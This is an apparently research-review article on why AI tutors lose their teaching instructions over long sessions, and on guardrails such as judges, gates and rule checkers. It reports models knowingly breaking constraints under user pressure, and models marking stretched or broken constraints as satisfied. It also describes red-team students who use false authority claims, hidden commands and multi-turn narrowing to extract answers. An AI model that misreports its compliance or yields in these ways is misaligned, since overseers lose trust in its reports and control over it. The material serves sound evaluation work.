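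The figures are for only one of the benchmark's 11 categories of harm, the student's relationship with the tutor, which covers trusting the AI too much, depending on it to make decisions, and becoming emotionally attached to it. Giving away answers and skipping the student's reasoning come mainly under other categories, which had high rates from the start. In physics, for example, the average rate of cognitive harm, which includes doing the student's thinking, rose from 73.6% to 85.9%.

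Average harm across all categories rose by 6.2 percentage points in physics, 6.3 in chemistry and 11.1 in maths. The relationship category accounts for much of this, since a 60-point rise in one of 11 equally weighted categories adds about 5.5 points to the average. Factual harm, such as false claims and misleading explanations, fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. The researchers call this the only exception to the general increase, but their published rates also show a fall in maths, where harm to students' ability to question and justify what they are told dropped from an average of 68% to 26% in the open-weight models.

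GPT-5-mini also changed much more than the overall averages suggest. Its average rate across the 11 categories was about 34% in single exchanges and 75% in longer dialogues, and the rate rose by roughly 40 points in every subject. It was by far the safest model in single exchanges but close to average in longer dialogues, so an operator who chose it for its single-exchange results would have greatly overestimated its safety in longer use.

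Even GPT-5-mini's results don't measure erosion, because the short and long tests contain different material. The short test uses single exchanges, each combining a science or maths problem with a student request designed to invite bad teaching. The long test uses dialogues with five to eight student messages that gradually push harder. In one example about the price of socks, the student first asks for clarification, then for a step-by-step explanation and some help, then demands the answer, and finally wants the tutor to do the whole problem. The last message is among the most demanding, so pressure increases with length.

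The longer test is also scored differently. Three judge models assess the whole interaction, using a different prompt from the one for single exchanges. If each reply independently had a 17.7% chance of showing relationship harm, and one such reply were enough to fail a conversation, the failure rate would be 62% after five replies and 79% after eight. The reported 77.8% falls within that range, so the increase could appear even if the tutor's behaviour never changed, although the judges may not have applied such a simple rule.

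The models also probably had no tutoring instruction. Hazra and colleagues describe the student messages, the models and the judges in detail, but they mention no tutoring prompt for the tested models in their account of the experiment. If there was none, the results show how the models respond to these students by default. That is still useful to a school that gives students an ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't show whether a tutoring instruction would lose its effect.

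The benchmark's most direct measure of leakage covers only single exchanges, in which about 14% to 38% of replies revealed the answer or a key intermediate step, depending on the model and subject. The longer test estimates whether the student's misconceptions, learning and motivation improve, so it provides no later leakage rate for comparison.

A small change would make the existing scripts more informative about erosion. A tester could give each model a tutoring prompt, then send the final demand from the socks dialogue in the first message of some conversations and after several cooperative rounds in others, using a new problem each time.

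## Finding the cause of erosion

A tutor may give more help in its twentieth reply than in its second for several reasons, and these need different remedies. Repeating the instruction makes sense if its influence fades as the conversation gets longer, but it is less likely to work if the model can still state the rule and breaks it anyway.

| Candidate cause | What a tester should see if it is right | Test that separates it from the others |
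|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Breaches rise with the amount of text, even with a cooperative student | Raise the model's attention to the system prompt and leave the conversation alone |
| Yielding without forgetting | The tutor states its rules correctly but breaks them when a student presses | Compare neutral and pressing students after the same history |
| Trained default | Replies move towards those of the same model with no tutoring instruction | Give the model the opposite instruction and see whether that holds |
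| Imitation of its own earlier replies | One breach makes the next more likely | Replace the earlier replies with compliant ones |
| Harder moments late in the session | The decline disappears when the same moment comes early | Put one problem and student message after short and long histories |

These causes can act together. The trained default may be why a tutor drifts towards explaining, while another cause may determine why this happens in round 20 and not in round 2. Harder moments only make it look as if the instructions have eroded.

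### Fading attention

When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads (the components that draw on earlier text) gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the head's output. If the system prompt is m tokens long, its share of the attention at position t is

π(t) = αₜ,₁ + αₜ,₂ + … + αₜ,ₘ

where αₜ,ᵢ is the weight on token i. In the simplest case, every token gets the same weight, and the prompt's share of the attention equals its share of the text. With a 300-token prompt and 250 more tokens per round, that share after n rounds is 300 / (300 + 250n), which gives 55% after one round, 11% after 10 and 6% after 20.

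Most of this fall comes early, with the share already down to 19% by the fifth round. Compliance can't simply follow the share. If it did, tutors would lose most of their restraint in the first few rounds, but Dongre and colleagues found no steady rise in drift over eight to ten rounds.

Real attention isn't uniform either. In 2024, Li and colleagues tracked π(t) in one attention head of Meta's LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. Under uniform attention, it would have fallen with every token, whoever wrote it.

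Li and colleagues explain the erosion geometrically. A language model represents each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. For a simplified language model, they prove that the tokens the model writes stay within a narrow cone of directions set by the system prompt. Tokens from the user can point outside that cone and widen it, so the prompt's directions make up a smaller part of it. The result for user messages assumes that their tokens point in random directions, but those in real messages don't.

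Li and colleagues say that they observed only that drift and fading attention occur together. They also measured the two in different models, with the drift results coming from the larger LLaMA2-chat-70B. To test the link, they developed split-softmax, which increases attention to the system prompt while the model is writing:

- for tokens in the prompt, α′ = α × πᵏ / π
- for all other tokens, α′ = α × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)

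The prompt's share changes from π to πᵏ, and the weights still add up to 1. The setting k lies between 0 and 1, and lower values increase the share more. With k = 0.5, a share of 11% becomes 33%.

The researchers tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-chat-70B with 20 pairings of five system prompts, in conversations of 16 turns. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before user messages, and with a method that exaggerates the difference the prompt makes to each predicted token. All three methods lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test more when applied more strongly. For the same drop in score, split-softmax kept the model following its instruction at least as well as the other methods.

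This supports the claim that attention to the prompt affects compliance. It is weaker evidence that falling attention caused the drift, because extra attention could improve compliance whatever had weakened it. Split-softmax did better than repetition near the start of the conversation, when attention had faded little, and worse in the later rounds. If it worked by restoring lost attention, its advantage should have come later, when more attention had been lost.

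*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) adds a control for this problem. Xiang gave Pythia-160m, a small research model, two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured how quickly the difference between the model's internal states shrank. The difference fell roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Xiang then increased the model's attention to the prompt to offset its shrinking share. As a placebo, Xiang added the same amount of attention to a stretch of text just after the prompt.

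| Condition | α in the last layer | Difference remaining after a 64-fold increase in t |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.65 | 7% |
| Extra attention to the prompt | 0.25 | 35% |
| Extra attention to later text (placebo) | 0.53 | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. Most of the improvement depended on directing attention to the prompt, so the prompt's shrinking share of attention seems to cause the loss of its trace in this model. The boost also raised perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 16%.

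A model can carry an internal trace of a rule without following it, and Xiang's test of behaviour gave less clear results. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B had a system prompt asking for French, while the user wrote in English and kept asking for the next chapter of a story. The French share of its replies fell from 90% in the first reply to between 81% and 87% in later ones. A boost that grew with the length of the conversation raised the share in the last three replies to 96%, and a constant boost of the same average strength raised it to 94%. If the problem were attention lost over time, the growing boost should have done clearly better. However, with only 32 conversations per condition, none of these differences is reliable.

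Xiang also found that attention weights can be misleading. Some tokens, often the first in the text, receive large weights without carrying much information. A tester who only plots π(t) for a tutor could therefore see a fall that has no effect on the tutor's teaching, or miss one that does.

### Yielding without forgetting

A model may break a rule that it can still recite. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this with the DriftBench benchmark. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs. Each brief set five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget, and also listed banned approaches. The analysis covers 2,116 runs.

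In the neutral condition, the user wrote "Continue." for several turns. In the pressure condition, the user asked for changes such as more novelty or an extra component. A third multi-turn condition combined this pressure with checkpoints after the second and fourth turns, where the model had to review the brief. After each of the first five turns, the software also copied the conversation and asked the model to restate its constraints in the copy, so the question and answer never appeared in the original conversation.

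The restatements were 97.3% accurate. Most of the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers ran into a length limit, and its accuracy rose to 100% when Kruthof reran them with a higher limit. The proposals themselves did less well:

| Condition | Mean adherence to the constraints, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Single turn | 3.77 |
| Six turns, neutral | 3.66 |
| Six turns, pressure | 3.45 |
| Six turns, pressure with checkpoints | 3.46 |

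The table seems to show a small effect of length and a larger one of pressure, but the judges differed between rows. Claude Opus 4.6 scored every model in the single-turn and pressure conditions. In the neutral and checkpoint conditions, GPT-5.4 scored the proposals by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it rated that model 0.81 points lower than Opus did where both judged it. Sonnet wrote about a seventh of the proposals, so the change of judge alone would lower the average by about 0.12 points. That is as large as the gap between a single turn and six neutral turns, so the neutral turns may have had no effect. Correcting for the change of judge would also raise the checkpoint average to about 3.58, a modest improvement on pressure alone.

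Kruthof's main measure is the share of pressure runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but did not fully respect them. With Opus as the judge, it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate under both judges, but the model with the highest rate differed. By Opus's scores, 91% of these failures stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. Human raters were stricter, and found a clear violation in 7.7% of the single-turn proposals they read and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

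Drift accounts for only part of the high rates. Opus rescored two of the models turn by turn. Under pressure, 42% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals fell short in the first turn, before the user had asked for any changes. This rose to 79% in the second turn and 87% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's adherence hardly changed. Gemini's sudden drop in adherence at the first push looks more like yielding to the user than gradually losing track of the brief.

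The models restated the constraints correctly, so they had not lost them. This doesn't rule out fading attention, because asking a model to restate the rules directs it to them, while asking for a better proposal does not. The checkpoints are better evidence because they bring the brief back into the recent text. They reduced Qwen3-235B's failure rate from 55.4% to 36.0% and Sonnet 4.6's from 98.7% to 86.8%. But distance from the brief can't be the main problem for three other models, whose rates changed little or not at all. Llama 3.3 70B went from 93.4% to 92.1%, Flash-Lite went from 76.3% to 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25.0%.

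Kruthof limited the conversations to six turns to rule out forgetting, and the longest filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. DriftBench therefore shows that models can give way to a user's requests without forgetting their instructions, but it can't show which of the two causes matters more after thirty rounds. Its task also differs from tutoring. A request for more novelty doesn't openly ask a model to break its constraints, whereas a student who demands the answer is asking for what the tutor must withhold.

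Asking a tutor whether it has followed its rules is a much worse test than asking it what the rules are. The models had to end with a checklist of their constraints. Five commercial models listed 229 constraints that a judge considered stretched or broken, and they marked 223 of them as satisfied and none as broken.

### The pull of the trained default

If erosion is a return to the behavior the model learned in training, a tutor should gradually become more like the same model without a tutoring instruction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found this pattern in models playing fictional characters. *DIAL* reports a similar result for models asked to express a particular concept. When the request appeared only at the start, two methods scored 0.14 and 0.20 by the tenth turn, compared with 0.16 for a model that never received the request.

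A model's return to its default behavior shows the direction of the drift but not its cause, because any weakening of the instruction, including fading attention, would have the same result. Comparing rules that oppose a model's habits with rules that don't provides more specific evidence.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a simulated server fault. In the second turn, the models read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five banned something, such as bullet points. The user then asked for a detailed report, always in the same words, at one of six points between turns 5 and 25. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time.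 Two of the other three models with results for each rule showed the same pattern, and the third, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke any rule.

Most models use bullet points by default but don't add incident numbers, so the split between the bullet-point ban and the required incident number is consistent with models returning to their defaults. It is also consistent with models imitating their earlier replies, since each one contains a required number to copy, while obeying the ban leaves nothing as obvious to copy.

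Gamage attributes the failures to attention spread over too much text. A control experiment in two other models suggests that this is not the full explanation. Adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, increased the failures. Neutral descriptions of similar length had much less effect, and Gamage estimates that the content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the increase. The amount of text would then explain a minority of the increase in one model and possibly none in the other.

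A tutoring prompt can contain both a requirement, such as "ask one question", and a prohibition, such as "do not give the final answer". If Gamage's pattern held for tutoring, a tutor would keep ending its replies with a question but do more and more of the student's work before asking it. The fourth reply in the invented session on 2(x + 3) = 16 is an example.

Models can follow bans more reliably than other kinds of rules. In DriftBench, they violated bans only 2.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of rule, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. A ban on a particular research method probably doesn't conflict with the model's habits. Rewording "do not give the answer" as a positive rule may therefore change little, because the instruction would still conflict with those habits.

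A more direct test would be to give the same model the opposite instruction, to explain every step fully, in sessions of the same length. If it were still explaining every step after forty rounds, while the Socratic tutor had stopped asking questions, the model's default behavior would be a likely cause. If it also lost its instruction and began to leave steps out, instructions in general would be weakening. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

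### Imitation of the tutor's own earlier replies

A model's earlier replies act as examples of how to continue, which can preserve an instruction as well as undermine it. When Xiang let small models write freely, the language of the prompt was still recognisable in their text after 512 tokens, although most of its other properties were not. Each sentence continued in the language of the one before. In the same way, a tutor that starts by asking questions could keep asking them until it gives one full explanation, which then becomes a different example to follow.

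Imitation has to be strong to cause much erosion on its own. Suppose a tutor has a 5% risk of breaking the rule after a compliant reply and a 30% risk after a breach. The share of its replies that break the rule would settle at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.70), or 6.7%, barely above the initial 5%. If the risk after a breach were 90%, the share would reach 27% by the tenth reply and eventually 33%.

In both cases, the per-turn risk of a first breach stays at 5%, because the tutor has no breach to copy until it makes one. Copying breaches would therefore lower per-turn compliance without raising the risk of a first breach, whereas fading attention should raise that risk. The two causes are harder to tell apart if the tutor copies smaller lapses, such as slightly longer hints, that don't yet count as breaches.

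Several experiments have looked for models imitating their own earlier outputs in other tasks. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that as a model's record of its own actions grew, its attention shifted from the system prompt to its earlier outputs, while attention to the user's side stayed about the same. Regularly clearing most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. But this removes both sides of the conversation, so the gain could also come from having less text.

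Editing only the model's replies tests their effect more directly. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which the user revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model rewrite its final reply. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But scores rose by 0.22 for tasks that involve calling software functions and fell by 0.13 for programming, where a model's earlier code is often useful. In a smaller set of conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies didn't change the effect, so shorter text wasn't the cause.

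The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure overstates the effect of a single reply, because each conversation had several chances to improve and a model can do better simply by trying again. When the researchers compared edited conversations with unedited ones that Qwen3-14B had also continued afresh, the average gain was 0.085. The effect hardly depended on how far back the replaced reply was, so a tutor's early lapse could matter as much as a recent one.

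Other studies also suggest that imitation contributes to erosion, but they do not establish how much. According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), most failures in its multi-turn tests originated in the model's previous replies. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos. Deleting their earlier replies raised accuracy in all six by 2.4 to 12.1 points, but this recovered only part of the accuracy lost by spreading the task over several turns.

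A tutor's replies often get longer over a conversation, and this may be partly because the model copies the length of its earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier reply in real chats with a one-sentence summary, and the median length of new replies fell by about a quarter.

These studies measured whether a model completed its task or gave a good answer. *IHDec* (2026) comes closest to testing rule-following. It used conversations in which users made requests that conflicted with the system prompt, and replaced the model's earlier replies with either a neutral sentence or replies to the user's messages with the conflicting requests removed. Both replacements reduced the decline over successive turns. Making the same replacements in a tutoring session would show how much the tutor's earlier breaches contribute to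 later ones.

### Harder moments late in a session

A tutor can take over more steps later in a session because the student is making more mistakes, even if the tutor hasn't changed. Suppose that throughout the session it takes over a step in 5% of its replies to correct student messages and 20% of its replies to mistakes. If mistakes rise from 20% of student messages early on to 60% later, the share of replies in which the tutor takes over a step rises from 8% to 14%.

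Harder moments can't explain all the drift in other kinds of conversation. Tests by Gamage, by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, and in *DIAL* held the requests constant and still found a decline. The fall in GPT-5's restraint on *MMTutorBench* was measured without this control.

### A diagnostic procedure for a tutor

A tester who has seen a tutor decline can work through these causes in order.

1. Write a new problem and a student message about it, and place them after 2 rounds in some conversations and after 30 in others. If the tutor does equally well in both, harder moments probably explain the original decline.
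2. Make a forked copy of a long conversation and ask the tutor there which kinds of help it may and may not give. Keep the answer out of the original. If the tutor gets the rules wrong, first check that the software is still sending the whole system prompt.
3. Run the same histories with a neutral student and with a pressing one, whose requests are equally forceful at both lengths.
4. Replace the tutor's earlier replies with compliant ones of similar length that still fit what the student says next. Also rerun the unedited conversations, because results can change between runs even at a model's most predictable setting.

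The table gives invented results for three tutors that all restate their rules correctly. Each figure is the share of final replies that break the instruction.

| History and student | Tutor A | Tutor B | Tutor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds, neutral student | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 30 rounds with compliant replies, neutral student | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| 30 rounds with the tutor's own replies, neutral student | 28% | 7% | 30% |
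| 2 rounds, pressing student | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 30 rounds with compliant replies, pressing student | 40% | 50% | 16% |

Tutor A breaks its instruction more often after a long history, even when every earlier reply was good and the student isn't pressing, so fading attention to the instruction is the leading explanation. Tutor B follows its instruction with neutral students at any length, but pressing students get it to break the instruction far more easily late in the session. Tutor C gets worse at following its instruction only when its own replies are in the history, which points to imitation of those replies. About 50 conversations in each condition would usually be enough to detect differences this large, provided the problems vary enough for the conversations to be independent.

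Tutor A needs a further test, because a longer history differs in more than the amount of text. The tester could compare 10 rounds of 500 tokens with 20 rounds of 250. A 300-token prompt would make up 6% of the text in both. If the breach rates match, the amount of text probably matters more than the number of exchanges. With an open-weight model, the tester can also increase attention to the system prompt, with a placebo like Xiang's. Testing the opposite instruction, to explain everything, would show whether the model's default behavior is adding to the problem.

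In some tutors, erosion will have more than one cause. A tutor might give in to a student who presses for the answer in round 5, then copy that reply for the rest of the session, even after the student has stopped asking. To check for this, the tester can have a student press for the answer on the first problem and cooperate on the second. If the tutor gives too much help on the second problem, the tester can replace only the replies in which it gave in and run the second problem again.

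## Keeping the tutor to its instructions during a session

An operator who builds a tutor on a commercial model usually can't retrain it or adjust its attention, but can control the text it receives before each reply and what happens to the reply before the student reads it. The cheapest measure is to repeat the rules. The most expensive measures pass each draft reply through other software, which may rewrite or replace it.

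### Restating the instructions

The tutor's software can restate an instruction by inserting another copy of it near the student's latest message. This mainly helps when the model's attention to the instruction has faded. DriftBench's checkpoints helped little with several models that could recall their rules but broke them anyway.

Restating the instructions gives the model more tokens to process, and how many more depends mostly on whether the software keeps the old copies in the conversation. Suppose the system prompt has 300 tokens, each student message has 50 and each reply has 200. Without any restatement, the model processes 54,500 input tokens over 20 rounds, because it processes the whole conversation again for every reply.

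| What the software adds after the first round | Extra input over 20 rounds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt every round, deleted after the reply | 5,700 tokens | 10% |
| Full prompt every round, kept in the history | 57,000 tokens | 105% |
| Full prompt every fifth round, deleted after the reply | 1,200 tokens | 2% |
| 40-token reminder every round, deleted after the reply | 760 tokens | 1% |

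*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested temporary insertions of this kind in 1,200 conversations of 14 rounds. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD who were telling a friend about their school day. Judge models rated the symptoms in every two-round stretch on a scale from 0 to 54. The last column shows how much each measure slowed the decline after the fourth round, when the insertions began.

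| Inserted text | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description of the student, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Correction written for the current conversation, up to five times | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

None of these measures stopped the drift, and a restatement's effect didn't last. The score rose by an average of 0.8 points in stretches with a full restatement and fell by an average of 5.2 in stretches without one, although the latter include the steep early decline. Using five restatements instead of three made little difference, but even five covered only a minority of the 14 replies, so the study can't show what a restatement before every reply would achieve. Restating the instructions that often is the obvious version to try for a tutor, since it adds only about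 a tenth to the input.

Correcting the model only when a monitor detected drift worked no better overall than correcting it on a fixed schedule. Monitoring was more useful for deciding what to correct. In the method shown in the last row of the table, a separate model compared recent behaviour with the start of the conversation and wrote two to four sentences of advice. A tutor might similarly receive the message "You did the last two calculations yourself; ask the student for the next one." The 87% probably overstates how well this method works, because the corrections and the final scores were based on the same list of symptoms.

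Advice that doesn't fit the student can make tutoring worse. In *REAT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave maths tutors advice from past sessions, which raised average teaching scores with simulated students by 2 to 4 points out of 100. But when the software chose at random among advice for students in a broadly similar state, the score was 86.7, lower than the 88.8 with the plain prompt.

The best place for the rules depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved a block of 160 rules for an essay from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku, fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and did not clearly change for Claude Sonnet 5. If the software puts rules in the student's message, it should remove anything the student types that imitates them.

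Much of the encouraging evidence for reminders comes from single requests. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), a prominent heading and a closing reminder often restored compliance with a formatting rule to 90–100%, but they worked less reliably when there were several rules. Dongre and colleagues inserted reminders into longer conversations and found that they reduced drift, though it sometimes resumed afterwards. The Boston University homework tutor repeated its main rule with every student message and still gave the complete answer in 12% of interactions.

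### Planning the reply or checking it afterwards

Zhao and colleagues tried two defences against their simulated students. In one, the tutor had to write down how it would guide the student before replying. In the other, a judge model checked each draft for the final answer, and a third model rewrote any draft that disclosed it. The table shows how often the tutor leaked the answer to the student that the researchers had fine-tuned to extract it.

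| Tutor model | Prompt alone | Reasoning first | Check and rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |

Both defences worked well for three of the four models. With Qwen-7B, reasoning helped more than checking, and the paper's description suggests this was because the software sent rewritten replies to the student without checking them again. Zhao and colleagues used the same judge to guard the tutor and to score it, so most of the leaks in the last column must have been in rewritten replies. Checking those replies too, and sending a fixed hint if they failed, should prevent many of these leaks. Sharing a judge also makes the low figures somewhat optimistic, since any leak the judge missed as a guard would probably go uncounted too.

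Having the tutor reason before it replies requires no second model, but how much this helped varied by subject. With Qwen-7B as the tutor, it cut leakage from 88% to 10% on multiple-choice questions and from 88% to 41% on programming exercises. Many newer models already reason before they reply, so an explicit planning step may help them less.

What the model reasons about also matters. *StateWise* (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B list the rules in force before each answer, in conversations where users added and cancelled rules. Without the list, compliance fell from 89% in the first turn to 65% in the eighth. When the model wrote the list, overall compliance was 21 percentage points lower than without it, and the lists were correct only 0.3% of the time. The same model did well in Zhao and colleagues' test, where the rule never changed and the model only had to plan how to follow it. An operator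 should therefore ask the tutor to plan its next move but have the software supply the rules.

Neither defence has published results that separate early turns from late ones. With reasoning, Qwen-7B's remaining leaks came after 12 turns on average, up from 6.3, but that average isn't enough to tell whether the tutor still became easier to persuade as the conversation went on.

### A supervisor that limits each reply

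Pisan built a tutor for two university courses on data structures that doesn't rely on the main model to decide how much help to give. For each student message, the software works through these steps:

1. A small model labels the message, for example as a question, an attempt or a demand for the solution.
2. Ordinary code chooses the highest permitted level of help from the student's record. It never reads the student's words, so the student can't argue with it.
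3. The main model writes a reply, with the permitted level stated at the end of its prompt.
4. A rule-based detector removes solution code.
5. If the turn is risky, a judge model compares the draft with the permitted level. When it objects, the main model tries once more, and the software sends a standard hint if that version still contains forbidden code.

The judge receives the draft, the limit and the course material, but not the student's message. This makes it harder for a student to influence the judge directly. The limit can't erode, because the code works it out again each time.

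Pisan set four criteria that the tutor had to meet before release:

- No C++ solution reaches a student.
- The judge sends back at most 5% of replies to honest requests for help with code, and the software blocks none of them.
- At least 95% of replies under pressure stay within the permitted level.
- No student passes a course exam by manipulating the tutor or through a grading failure.

Scripted students then tested the system. One was honest but stuck, one kept demanding code, one made claims such as "my TA said it is fine", and one hid commands in its messages. In the first full run, the judge sent back 43% of replies to the honest student, and only 54% of replies under pressure appeared to stay within the limit. Pisan found and fixed these problems over four runs:

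| Problem | Fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The auditing model rejected legitimate citations | It had not received the course material | Supply the material, which showed true compliance to be about 77% |
| The tutor gave fragments of code under pressure | The detector ignored short fragments | Use a stricter detector when the limit allows no code |
| The judge rejected reasonable debugging hints | The limit was too low for confident students | Allow a description in words when a student shows code |
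| The tutor invented citations | Its prompt required a source for every course claim | Cite only material that the software has retrieved |
| The tutor named the exact bug in words | The prompt for low levels of help was too vague | Point to an area of the code and ask one question |
| The judge rejected a general fact about C++ | It treated the fact as a claim about the course | Require sources only for course-specific claims |

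In the final run, the judge sent back none of the replies to the honest student, and every reply under pressure stayed within the limit.

Pisan calls this sequence an "over-help ladder", descending from leaked solutions to naming the exact bug to citing too many facts. Only the code fragments and the named bug are cases of too much help, and the other problems were faults in the measurement, the limits or the citation rules. The sequence is more useful as an argument for recording why a judge rejects a reply. The rejection rate for honest students stayed at 43% in the first two runs, and Pisan found the remaining causes only after the software began saving the judge's reasons.

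The perfect final scores come from about two dozen turns, in the same scripts that Pisan had used to find the faults. Even if all 24 replies had been under pressure, the true compliance rate could be as low as 86%. Pisan also reports no comparison of early and late turns. The case that this design works late in a session is therefore based on its mechanism, since there is no direct measurement of erosion.

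### A gate between the draft and the student

Kadir separates deciding how much to reveal from writing the reply. A selector chooses one of the system's five limits on help. A gate allows a worked answer only if a teacher's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy authorises it for that problem. A model called the renderer then writes the reply. Before the student receives it, a rule-based checker looks for forbidden numbers, equations and operations. In a stricter mode, a second model also reads the whole conversation and judges the draft. If the draft fails either check, the software sends a fixed reply that suits the chosen limit.

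Kadir applied different versions of the gate to the same 599 replies from Gemini 3.5, and also scored two alternatives without a gate. A panel of three Gemini models counted leaks and rated helpfulness from 1 to 2.

| Version | Replies replaced | Leaks flagged by most judges | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no gate | 0 | 181 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, rule-based checker | 503 | 11 | 1.39 |
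| Gemini 3.5, strictest gate | 581 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Fixed replies that help with a subgoal | – | 0 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 with a tutoring prompt, no gate | 0 | 19 | 1.90 |

The strictest gate eliminated the flagged leaks by replacing 97% of the replies. The operator is then paying for a language model but mostly sending stock text, and the fixed replies in the fourth row scored slightly higher for helpfulness. Gemini 2.5 with a tutoring prompt leaked far less than the unguarded Gemini 3.5 and was almost as helpful. The comparison can't show whether the model or the prompt was responsible, because both differ, but it is a good reason to improve the prompt and try other models before adding a gate.

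The gate did less damage in a later test with 40 new problems and 12 kinds of attack. The number of conversations in which most judges flagged a leak fell from 42 to 8 out of 480. The software replaced 336 of 800 replies. But the judges are poor at spotting leaks. Three people who rated a sample of the conversations found leaks in 27% of the original versions and 13% of the released ones.

The gate was also weaker against attacks spread over several turns. It reduced flagged leaks from 22 to 2 in the 320 single-turn conversations, but only from 20 to 6 in the 160 longer ones. Four of those six came from students who narrowed down the answer by repeatedly asking about its range. Each reply reveals little, but together the replies reveal the number. Six of the eight remaining leaks involved the same problem, so the difference between short and long attacks is uncertain.

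Rule-based checks can miss every leak when answers are disguised in a new way. After Kadir revised the rule-based checker, it caught every leak in the examples used for the revision but none in a new set that disguised the answers. The model-based check caught 83% of the leaks in the new set.

### How a fresh check contains erosion

A check on the tutor's replies can work as well in round 40 as in round 2 if its input stays short. Pisan's judge receives only one draft and one limit each time, while the tutor must follow its prompt after thousands of words of conversation. But a check that sees only one draft can miss leaks that build up over several replies. One solution is to also give it a list of what the tutor has already revealed, instead of the full conversation.

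Checking drafts also keeps bad examples out of the conversation. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models histories of up to 50 turns and edited the earlier replies to follow or break a rule, such as using bullet points. All four models followed the rule more often when the earlier replies had followed it, and the effect was larger in longer conversations. A tutor could likewise imitate its own breaches, so the software must delete rejected drafts from the history and save only the replies the student received.

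The check still has to catch most breaches. Let r be the chance that a draft breaks the instruction, s the share of such drafts that the check catches, and f the share of good drafts it rejects by mistake. If every replacement follows the instruction, then

breaches that reach the student = r × (1 − s)

replies replaced = r × s + (1 − r) × f

This table is for a check that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly rejects 5% of good drafts. The draft figures assume a tutor whose compliance starts at 95% and falls at the average rate in SEQUOR.

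| Round | Drafts that break the instruction | Breaches that reach the student | Replies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% | 14% |
| 50 | 31% | 3.1% | 31% |

By the fiftieth round, the model has become much worse at following the instruction, but the student still sees few breaches because the software replaces almost a third of the model's replies. If the replacements are stock hints, the teaching still becomes blander. An operator should therefore track how often the check intervenes at each round, since the decline may not show in the released replies alone. If the check caught only 10% of breaches, as Kadir's panel did when compared with human raters, 28% of replies in the fiftieth round would still break the instruction.

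### Delay, refused help and students who stay stuck

Every check makes the student wait longer. If the tutor takes four seconds to write a reply and the judge takes one, the student waits five seconds, or ten if the reply needs a rewrite and a second check. The student also can't start reading while the model is still writing. Pisan limits the delay by using the judge only on risky turns and holding back only blocks of code until the detector has examined them.

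Strict checks also block help that students should get. *Relying on LLMs* (2026) interviewed computing instructors, several of whom wanted tutors to guide students by default on programming quizzes instead of leaving them to choose a study mode. But the instructors also wanted the tutor to show empathy and explain its plan, so that students wouldn't feel deserted. One suggested that the tutor promise at the start to "provide the correct solution at the end". A tutor can keep that promise only if its rules define what counts as the end and its checks allow the solution at that point.

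Leakage tests can count a stuck student as a success. When the tutor, Qwen-32B, reasoned before replying to the fine-tuned student, it gave the answer in 3% of conversations and the student stated it in 4%. The other 93% ended without an answer from either. The result is weak evidence about real pupils, but an honest student who made no progress would have produced the same good score.

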